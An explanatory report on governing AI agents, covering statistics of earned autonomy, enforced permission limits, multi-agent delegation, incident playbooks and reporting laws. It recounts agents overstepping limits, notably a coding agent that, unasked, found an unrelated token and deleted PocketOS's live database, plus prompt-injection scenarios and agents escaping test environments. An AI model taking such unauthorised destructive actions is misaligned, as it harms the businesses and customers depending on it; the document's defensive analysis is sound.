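A clean record is more persuasive the longer it gets, and simple statistics can show by how much. Suppose that an agent fails with probability p on each action, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

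(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly too high for short records, so the first two rows below use the exact formula.

| Actions without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The right-hand column shows the highest failure rate that the record cannot rule out, and the agent's true rate may be far lower. The first row comes from Taneja and Weber's *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which criticises the common practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten successes are not enough to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes software that controls agents' actions, but their arithmetic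 is standard.

Current schemes do not always require enough evidence. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a design that scores an agent over its last 50 actions. An agent with 50 clean actions could still plausibly have a failure rate of almost 6%. The score alone would therefore be weak evidence for full autonomy, though the design also relies on planted test cases and outside controls. The Agentic Trust Framework requires eight weeks without a critical incident, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the agent acts. Eight clean weeks would rule out critical failure rates above about 1 in 27 for an agent that takes ten actions a week, and above about 1 in 75,000 for one that issues 4,000 refunds a day. A minimum number of actions would be a better requirement than a minimum time.

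The time it takes to collect 30,000 clean actions depends on how common the action is. The retailer's agent issues that many refunds in about a week, but only 40 a day are for $500 or more, so a separate record for those would take about two years. The biggest decisions are usually the rarest, so evidence builds up most slowly where the deployer needs it most. Someone also has to check that each action was correct, which costs $45,000 for 30,000 refunds at $1.50 a review. If one refund is wrong, the agent needs about 47,000 actions in total to support the same claim.

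At 4,000 refunds a day, even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means a wrong refund every two and a half days.

The calculation also assumes that actions are independent, and an agent's actions often aren't. If 3,000 customers return the same kind of shoe for the same reason, the agent has shown only that it can handle one situation repeatedly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares the confidence of someone who assumes independence with that of a sceptic who doubts it. The two are similar at first. As tests without failures accumulate, the first approaches certainty, while the sceptic's confidence can peak and then fall towards zero, because a very long run without a failure may also suggest that the tests keep repeating one another.

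A more serious difficulty is that people were checking the agent while it built up its record. Weber and Taneja (2026) point out in *The Digital Apprentice* that every action that counts towards promotion is one that a reviewer allowed. The record therefore measures how often the agent and the reviewer fail together, but the deployer needs to know how often the agent will fail alone. Weber and Taneja know of no way to work this out from the record itself. If the reviewer has stopped paying attention, the record is even less reliable, because it counts mistakes as successes. To guard against this, they recommend planting errors for the reviewer to catch. The deployer can also count the reviewer's rejections as failures of the agent, and check a sample of approved actions against what happened later, such as whether the returned goods ever arrived.

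### When the model or the task changes

The 3/n calculation applies to a particular agent doing a particular mix of tasks. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the retailer has a different agent, which may make fewer mistakes overall but still make some that the old one never did. It might misread the rule on sale items and refund all of them, and the old model's 30,000 clean refunds are no evidence that it won't. A new task raises the same problem, because an agent that handles refunds well may be poor at warranty claims, where it has to judge whether the customer broke the product.

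Resetting an agent's record after each model update is cautious but may be unworkable. The Agentic Trust Framework's minimum times for reaching Principal, its highest level of autonomy, add up to 14 weeks. If a reset sends the agent back to Intern, a company that changes models every three months will never have a Principal agent unless it delays some updates.

Defenders of earned autonomy reply that an old record can keep part of its value. Self-driving car researchers have studied this for years, because a car's software and surroundings change too. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. In the paper's example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, so a thousand winter scenarios without a failure are worth about as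 much as 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

An agent with 30,000 clean actions would not necessarily keep the same proportion, because that proportion depends on the assessor's assumptions. The example also involves a change of season, not of software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods that do cover changes to the system itself, but these methods assume some reason to believe that the change was an improvement. A new model's better test scores are such a reason only if the tests resemble the agent's actual work.

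Another reply is that the deployer does not need to prove everything at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. A new type might complete around a thousand test flights before certification, while the whole fleet may make more than 100 million over its lifetime. No test programme could cover that many flights, so regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft then in service. If those months pass safely, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

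The same reasoning works for agents. Someone who starts with no idea of an agent's failure rate and then sees 1,000 clean actions should put the probability that the next 100 are also clean at about 91%. For the next 1,000, the probability is only 50%. The retailer could therefore let a new model issue 100 refunds alone, then a few hundred, and expand from there. This approach works well when an early failure is tolerable. Aircraft makers also have extensive engineering evidence that their software is sound before the first passenger boards, but deployers of agents have much less.

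Testing before release can supply some of the missing evidence. In the AWS design, every change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers a set of tests, including attempted attacks, and a single unauthorised action during an attack blocks the release. Simulated refunds don't affect real customers, so a deployer can run tens of thousands overnight, but they show only how the agent handles situations that someone thought to simulate.

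The amount of evidence required can also depend on how much harm a failure would do. Taneja and Weber propose tolerating a failure rate of 10% for edits to documentation, which takes 29 clean actions in a row, and 2% for changes to business software, which takes 149. Even a company that changes models often can collect that much evidence. But in their scheme, 13 of the 33 types of action never become automatic, including deleting code repositories, using credentials and releasing software to live systems. They argue that a clean record doesn't make these actions recoverable.

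## The case for fixed limits on what agents can do

Fixed limits don't depend on a reviewer noticing a bad action, as human approval does, or on the deployer judging the agent's reliability correctly, as earned autonomy does. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, even if it misreads its task, follows an attacker's hidden instructions or is switched to a new model overnight. It takes 30,000 actions without a failure to show that an agent's failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, but a deployer who knows the agent's permissions can tell on the first day how much harm it could do.

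Cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US) favour tight limits. Their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A rule in an agent's instructions is text that the model processes along with the task, the files it has opened and everything else in its context. The rule makes a forbidden action less likely, but the model can still request the action, and the request will go through. An enforced limit acts on the request itself. If an agent requests a $900 refund, the payment system checks the limit on the agent's account, which is $200, and rejects the request regardless of what led the model to make it.

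Privacy tests suggest that instructions can be a weak safeguard. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, cite experiments in which models summarised meetings involving several parties. The models leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even when the prompt included explicit privacy instructions. Organisations can instead enforce a limit by giving the agent placeholders in place of names and account numbers. A separate program then fills in the real values only where the agent has permission to disclose them.

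It also matters where the developer enforces the limit. If the agent's own software blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still write a short program that deletes them, and the block may not catch it. If the storage system rejects all deletions from the agent's account, both routes fail. Deployers should test the limit whichever method they use. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before launch to confirm that the restrictions hold.

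Instructions are still useful for rules that no permission system can express, such as refusing refunds for goods the customer has damaged. IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review when a deployer has to rely on instructions.

### The main limits

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. IMDA adds that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That is usually still more than a single task needs, and narrow tools can restrict it further. The retailer's agent could have a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an amount, and always pays the card used for the order. Hidden instructions to send $9,000 to an unfamiliar account would then fail, because the tool has no field for an account number.

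Credentials such as passwords and access tokens often still work after they are needed and are left in files where an agent may find them. IMDA therefore recommends granting authority only for a set time or session. Suppose a company issues a token once a week and each token expires after an hour. If an agent finds the latest token at a random moment, there is a 1 in 168 chance that it still works. Expiry offers little protection, however, if the agent can request a new token at any time.

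Read-only access suits agents that diagnose faults or write reports. It protects data from damage but not from disclosure, so an agent that reads customer records should not also be able to send emails or upload files. Permission to change live systems is riskier. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. The agent should only have cleaned up duplicates, but because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, it erased the live site and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete live systems, the deletion would have failed with an error message.

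Spending and rate limits cap the harm from access that the agent does need. If the retailer's agent can issue refunds of up to $200 alone, the most it can lose is:

maximum loss = refunds per hour × $200 × hours until somebody stops the agent

An agent stuck in a loop might issue a refund of up to $200 every second, which could cost $1.44 million over two hours. The agent normally issues about 160 such refunds an hour, so a limit of 300 an hour would rarely slow it down. The limit would reduce the maximum loss over the same two hours to $120,000. If the refunds were of average size, $38, the loss would be about $23,000.

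Separation of duties prevents anyone from both starting and approving a consequential action. An agent that can add suppliers to the payment system, for example, should not be able to pay them.

Backups reduce the damage when the other limits fail, as long as the agent cannot delete them too. The deployer should keep them under a separate account whose credentials the agent cannot access. A delay before deletions take effect also helps, because it gives people time to reverse a mistake. But neither measure can recall money or confidential data that has left the company.

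### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system used for testing. When it found a mismatch in its credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed every other operation, including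 deletion. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

According to Crane, the backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, three days after the deletion, he posted that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

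*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane complains that customers cannot restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some that work only for one project or environment, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Crane still has a point, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted by operation, so a token limited to the live environment might also have been able to delete the live database. On backups, Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. This was little help to Crane while nobody could tell him whether Railway could restore his data.

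PocketOS's project file and Cursor's own instructions told the agent not to take destructive actions unless the user asked. But the rule that the agent quoted afterwards was about "git" commands, which manage versions of code, and did not literally cover storage volumes. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and this list became widely known as its confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, warns that an agent's account of its actions may have no causal connection to what happened, and advises relying on session logs instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but this advice is sound.

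A different limit could have interrupted each step:

| What happened | Limit that would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Keep tokens in a store that the agent cannot read |
| The old token still worked | Make tokens expire soon after the job they are for |
| A token for managing domains could delete storage | Restrict the token to domain operations |
| A task in the test environment affected the live database | Give the agent credentials that work only in the test environment, and no access to others |
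| Railway deleted the volume immediately | Delay deletions, or require a person to confirm them through a separate channel |
| The backups disappeared with the data | Keep backups under a separate account |

Any of the first five limits would probably have saved the database, and the last would have made recovery much quicker. PocketOS could have applied some of these itself, but others depended on Railway. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, and the company has since extended this to the interface the agent used.

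Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through a service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent connected this way can still misuse a tool it has. If it can also run commands and find an old token, it can bypass the service altogether, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard. Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

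### When several agents work together

Companies have long set limits on what fallible employees can do. Reid and colleagues find that four of their practices extend well to agents: giving each role only the permissions it needs, separating duties, keeping audit trails and checking suppliers.

Other practices rely on human characteristics that agents lack. Escalating a problem to a manager works when mistakes develop at a human pace, but a fault can spread through a group of agents before anyone reads the alert. The threat of dismissal or legal liability does not deter an agent. Employees tend to make different mistakes, whereas a hundred agents built to the same specification can all have the same flaw.

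Shared flaws weaken the separation of duties when one agent checks another. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a different model for the second agent may help, but the two agents' errors will not be independent. Separate permissions still prevent either agent from completing a payment alone, but they do not make the second agent's approval reliable.

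Delegation can also defeat a limit that works for each agent individually. Suppose the retailer's customer service agent cannot issue refunds above $200, but a finance agent can. If the finance agent treats any request from another agent as authorised, the customer service agent can get a $900 refund by asking for it. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues recommend reducing authority each time one agent delegates to another, and checking it again at every sensitive action. If an agent can start other agents, stopping it should stop them too. The agents it starts should also have a time limit in case the stop signal fails, and the platform should cap how many can run at once.

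Messages between agents need limits as well. Reid and colleagues describe a company chatbot that passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The message omits the departure city and cabin class, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have blocked the booking until somebody filled in the missing details.

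Restricting access does not prevent every failure of this kind. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, looking for the list, created an empty file with a matching name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. The agents created and read shared files as part of their normal work, so banning this would have stopped useful work too. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each file and on what evidence.

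These controls are easiest to apply when one organisation governs every agent. If a customer's agent requests a refund, the retailer can limit only its own agent's actions, and it may need proof of whom the customer's agent represents.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues from the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should build systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

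The argument is based on a scale of how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths a developer has written; at the third, it selects tools and their inputs; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At these four levels, the developer controls what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the fifth level, the model writes and runs new code, so it may create a security breach that no developer foresaw or a process that overrides a safeguard.

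Mitchell and colleagues consider how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as the range of tasks an agent can help with, but the risks to safety, security and privacy grow too. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify these risks.

The PocketOS case supports part of this argument. The agent wrote its own deletion command and sent it directly to Railway, without using a supplied deletion tool, so a list of approved tools would have been a poor guide to what it could do.

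How much the proposal would prohibit depends on the meaning of "predefined constraints". The researchers' table of levels mentions only creating and running new code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely, so a ban on that would rule out one of the most widely used kinds of agent. Their written definition is narrower and would allow an agent to write any code inside an isolated environment, using an account that cannot reach live systems. This version is much easier to defend and is close to what supporters of fixed limits already recommend. However, it depends on the isolation working, and agents have got out of test environments at AI laboratories.

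Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error or help researchers understand human intelligence. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. This is reasonable, but their evidence does not show where the limit should be. They reviewed products and earlier writing in early 2025, and did not measure how much harm increases from one level of autonomy to the next. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The example is a good argument for human checks before irreversible decisions, but it is little help in deciding whether an agent should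 be allowed to write code.

### Whether tight limits make agents useless

An agent with very little access may be safe mainly because it does very little. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an agent also makes it less flexible in solving problems. When they consulted Australian companies and other industry representatives, they found that public-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook. An agent investigating a failed software release needs more freedom, because nobody knows beforehand which log or system contains the cause. The five-country guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would exclude much of the work companies most want agents to do.

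The usual reply is that limits can vary by task. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether somebody could reverse it, and whether human review was practical. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it can investigate freely but needs an engineer's approval to make repairs. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems. Replacing the old ticketing system took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, so an agent can be worth having even if the most dangerous tasks are off limits.

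The Dayos scheme also shows how hard it is to sort tasks correctly. It treats requests for access as low-risk and fully reversible, but changes to permissions as high-risk. These categories can overlap, since granting access often means changing somebody's permissions. The company can withdraw the access later, but it cannot take back information the person has already copied. IMDA gives no error rates for the agent, so it is unclear how often such cases arise.

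The pharmaceutical company MSD varies its limits by how independently an agent acts. Agents with little autonomy go through a light approval process, while the most autonomous ones must wait until MSD has software that enforces its policies while agents run. MSD also confines agents built into other companies' products to those products by default. An agent in a sales application can work with the sales records in that application, but its mistakes cannot spread to MSD's other systems.

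Limits could also change during a task. An agent repairing software might begin with read-only access and, once it has found the fault, receive permission to change one system for an hour. IMDA recommends a clear process for granting extra access, but notes that most current authorisation systems use fixed permissions and handle changing needs poorly. A person or an automated rule must also determine when the extra access is justified. This requires some of the judgement that fixed limits were supposed to make unnecessary, although there are fewer decisions than if a person approved every action.

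Adjusting access helps least when the task itself requires a dangerous permission. The retailer's agent cannot issue refunds without being able to pay out money. A $200 maximum and an hourly limit cap how much it can lose, but it can still refund a customer who kept the shoes.

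## The case for preparing to fail, and how an incident playbook works

Some failures will get past every check. Suppose that 40 of the retailer's 4,000 daily refunds are wrong, and that three independent checks each miss one mistake in ten. One mistake in 1,000 still gets past all three, which means a wrong refund about every 25 days. Checks often miss the same mistakes, so the true number is probably higher. The cost then depends on how quickly somebody stops the agent and how much the organisation can put right:

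damage = harm per hour × hours until somebody stops the agent − harm that the organisation can reverse

Approval, earned autonomy and fixed limits mainly make failures rarer or smaller. Preparation shortens failures and makes more of the harm reversible. It also helps with failures that nobody predicted. An approval checkpoint covers only the actions that somebody thought to list, whereas a tested backup restores a deleted database whether the cause was a confused agent, a hijacked agent or a careless employee.

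An incident playbook is a written plan for who does what when a given kind of failure occurs. It saves time mainly by settling questions beforehand. At two in the morning, an engineer who doesn't know whether she may switch off a system that serves customers will look for someone to ask while the agent keeps running.

Preparation can also prevent overreaction. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and warns that organisations which cannot see or isolate a fault tend to shut down everything. In one of its invented scenarios, an attacker plants an instruction in a company's FAQ, and the call-centre assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. An unprepared company never finds the cause and suspends its use of AI, while a prepared one detects the change, switches to a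 backup FAQ and keeps the service running. The scenario illustrates a plausible danger but is not evidence for it.

Preparing to respond to incidents helps least when the harm is both fast and irreversible. No response team could have stepped in during the nine seconds of the PocketOS deletion, and none can make a file confidential again once outsiders have read it. Against such harm, an organisation has to rely on measures it put in place beforehand.

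### From preparation to review

Most playbooks follow the incident response guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, adapts that guidance to AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The phases keep their usual names, but the work in each changes when an agent's behaviour caused the incident.

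Preparation starts with a list of the organisation's AI systems, including who owns each one, what data it uses and how critical it is. The organisation then decides who may stop each system and checks that it is recording enough to investigate an incident later. Ordinary system logs don't contain enough detail for an agent. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the prompt, the response, the model version, the documents retrieved, every tool call, and a session number that links them. Investigators need the original output because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Prompts can contain personal data and take up a lot of storage, so the organisation should decide at the design stage how long to keep them.

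Preparation should also include suppliers. In another of the AI Safety Institute's scenarios, an agent ships goods in the middle of the night after reading a report that contains hidden instructions. The model's developer says the model is normal, the company that supplied the agent says the command was unexpected, and the investigation stalls. A contract that specifies who must provide which logs, and how quickly, would give the deployer better evidence than these replies.

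Incidents without an intruder are harder to detect because the usual security alarms may not go off. The signs are more likely to appear in the results, such as a jump in refunds or a run of complaints, so staff, customers and suppliers need a way to report them. The AI Safety Institute notes that many AI incidents first look like ordinary security incidents, and that only later analysis points to the AI system. It therefore makes sense to organise playbooks by symptom. An engineer can look up "refunds are far above normal" at night, even if she may not identify the cause as "model error" until the next day.

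In triage, responders decide how serious the incident is and whom to call. They consider how far the harm has spread, which customers it affects and whether the law requires a report. With an agent, they also need to know whether it is still acting and where else it has applied the same misunderstanding. If it misread a rule, the error affects every case the rule covers, and other agents may already have acted on the results. Responders also need to find out whether an attacker caused the failure, since an attacker may try again, but they can usually stop the agent before they know.

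Containment means stopping a failure from spreading. In an ordinary breach, responders isolate machines and lock accounts. With an agent, they can also remove a single tool, block a source of data or switch to an earlier model. If the agent has memory, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting it. A reset can erase the note that misled the agent, which is one reason the coalition's framework calls for forensic copies before containment. That order is right for memory, but a payment tool should be disabled before any files are copied, because disabling it destroys no evidence and waiting lets more money out.

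Recovery from a break-in usually means removing the intruder's code and closing the gap. An agent's failure may come from its instructions, a document it read, its memory, its permissions or the model itself. The deployer can often change everything except the model on the same day. Most deployers rent the model and cannot retrain it, but they can return to an earlier version if the supplier still offers one, move to a different model, or restrict the agent until the supplier has a fix. If they change the model, they need new evidence that the agent is reliable.

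Testing the fix takes more than one attempt. Suppose the agent gets a certain request wrong one time in five. If the fix did nothing, the agent still has an 80% chance of getting the request right on a single retry, and an 11% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends bringing a system back gradually, with closer monitoring than usual and approval from leadership at key stages.

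Under the framework, the organisation reviews an incident within one or two weeks of its end. Reviewers look for weaknesses in the system instead of somebody to blame, and assign each improvement an owner. It is more useful to find that a rule was ambiguous, an alert came late or a permission was too wide than that "the agent made a mistake". The requests that the agent got wrong should also become permanent tests for every later model.

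### Two frameworks and the decision to stop

The Coalition for Secure AI and the AI Safety Institute both build on NIST's guidance, but they prepare for somewhat different failures. The coalition covers only security. Its list of incidents includes an agent taking unexpected actions, and gives the mild example of an assistant that closes a curtain when somebody says "thanks". But all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data or instructions planted in an agent's memory. The institute defines an AI incident more broadly, as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate. This definition covers mistakes an agent makes without being attacked. Even so, two of the institute's three scenarios involve planted instructions, and the third concerns mislabelled training data. Neither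 document has a ready-made playbook for an agent that simply misreads a rule.

The coalition's framework is the more practical of the two. The institute describes its book as a conceptual framework and leaves detailed procedures for later publications. The coalition's playbooks use a machine-readable format so that some steps can run automatically. In the prompt injection playbook, the response depends on where the hostile instruction came from. If it was in a user's message, the responder suspends the session and asks a person to review it. If it was in a retrieved document, the responder filters the document or removes the offending content. If it was in the agent's configuration, the agent goes offline. The security team receives an alert in all three cases.

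The Coalition for Secure AI and the AI Safety Institute assign responsibility at different levels. In the Coalition's example, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline. The commander consults the lawyers before an AI engineer shuts the model down, and the communications staff are told. The lawyers are accountable for what the organisation tells outsiders. The AI Safety Institute wants executives, such as the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer, to lead the preparations and secure a lasting budget. This is sensible, but the organisation still has to decide who may stop an agent at night.

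The institute aims for partial halting, in which responders disconnect one tool or outside service, or swap one model, and leave the rest running. It rates systems by observability, which is how well people can see what the system is doing and why, and controllability, which is how precisely they can limit it. People who can control a system but can't observe it tend to stop too much of it, because they can't tell which part is at fault. Without control, they can only watch.

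In the longer term, the institute envisions an AI system called an "Incident Judge", which would infer the cause of a failure and choose the most limited containment that would work. In one scenario, the response is over before any person intervenes. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts AI tools for analysing evidence but warns that attackers can target them, and suggests running them in isolation. Its caution seems justified, because the institute reports no tests of an Incident Judge, which would need the power to halt any part of the system and could cause an outage if it made a mistake. A simple rule, such as suspending the refund tool when refunds reach three times their usual level, is nearly as fast and much easier to check.

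For now, a deployer can combine the coalition's named commander with the institute's partial halting. When responders don't yet know which part has failed, they should stop more of the system than they think necessary and restore each part once they have cleared it.

### What organisations do after an incident

Research on real responses to AI incidents relies mostly on press reports. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (March 2026, since revised), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each with one news article. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract the actions that organisations, courts and others had reportedly taken. It found none in 2,803 articles. It then sorted 6,893 of the remaining entries, giving each up to five labels.

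The labels extend an MIT taxonomy that covers governance, technical security, operational processes, and transparency, and is drawn from published frameworks. The researchers added four categories for responses that the taxonomy did not treat separately. The ranges below cover the three databases.

| Added category | Share of classified entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting or withdrawing a system | 20–25% | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority |
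| Legal and regulatory action | 34–45% | A US court fined two lawyers and their firm over case citations that ChatGPT had invented |
| Financial and market measures | 13–16% | A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed |
| Avoidance and denial | 3–4% | A company says it obeyed the law and refuses to remove a system |

The most common single response was to investigate the incident, which appeared in 30–43% of entries. Investigations were reported more often than restrictions on the system, but some restrictions may have gone unreported, because journalists are more likely to hear of a lawsuit or an official inquiry than of an engineer disabling a feature. Popchanovska and colleagues expect silence and delay to be undercounted for the same reason.

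The sorting seems reasonably reliable. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and the model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. Another AI model checked 375 extracted statements and judged 87% of them faithful to the article. But some incidents appear in more than one database, the sample covers every kind of AI and not just agents, and some reported actions were only promises. The study also does not measure whether any response worked. Its main lesson for somebody writing a playbook is that courts and regulators often become involved, so lawyers and communications staff should be included in the plan from the start.

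### Whom the law requires organisations to tell

For most deployers, the most pressing deadline comes from data protection law rather than AI law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody's rights at risk. Breaches include accidental loss, destruction and disclosure, so an agent that deletes customer records by mistake can cause one. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws.

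The AI laws cover fewer organisations and mostly more serious harm.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisation that controls the data | Personal data breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
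| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

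The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules concerns Chapter III of the Act, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Once the rules apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately.

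California's law took effect in January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes. Pozza, Scott and White report that New York's law uses the same thresholds but has a much shorter standard deadline. In New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of such a model, or its theft, if this leads to death or bodily injury. The same article gives maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

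New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. The statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Reporting*, also lets developers amend a report later, so they need not wait for a complete explanation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, the state will publish only anonymised totals in an annual report, so other companies may learn little from any single incident.

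### A night of wrong refunds

An invented incident shows how these parts fit together. At 22:00 on a Monday, the retailer moves its refund agent to a new version of the model. The new version misapplies the rule on final-sale items, which customers cannot return, and from 22:40 it grants every refund requested for them. It makes two wrong refunds a minute, averaging $45 each, which costs the retailer $5,400 an hour. No wrong refund reaches the $200 threshold for human approval. Added to the usual 60 refunds an hour at night, they bring the agent's total to 180 an hour, well below its limit of 300.

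The playbook has three levels of severity:

- Level 3: the loss is under $1,000 and has stopped. Staff deal with it in working hours.
- Level 2: the loss is over $1,000 or still growing. The on-call engineer acts at once and wakes the incident commander.
- Level 1: the loss is over $50,000, or the incident affects personal data or anyone's safety. The commander also wakes a lawyer and an executive.

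The playbook also sets out decision rights by naming the people who may pause, stop or restart a system. The on-call engineer may suspend any single tool without asking, and the commander may shut down the whole agent. A restart needs approval from both the commander and the head of finance, because restarting by mistake could repeat the loss, which would be worse than losing some of the retailer's goodwill through an unnecessary stop.

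| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | An alert reports that refunds for sale items are far above normal |
| 01:10 | The on-call engineer checks ten of the refunds, finds all ten wrong and declares level 2 |
| 01:20 | She suspends the refund tool, and the payments stop |
| 01:35 | The commander notices that the agent is still promising refunds, and sends all questions about returns to a fixed message |
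| 01:50 | The engineer copies the evidence before anybody changes the agent |
| 03:00 | The team finds that 40 confirmation emails, some to customers in the EU, contain another customer's name and address; the commander raises the incident to level 1 |
| 07:00 | The payment company cancels 90 refunds that it has not yet completed |

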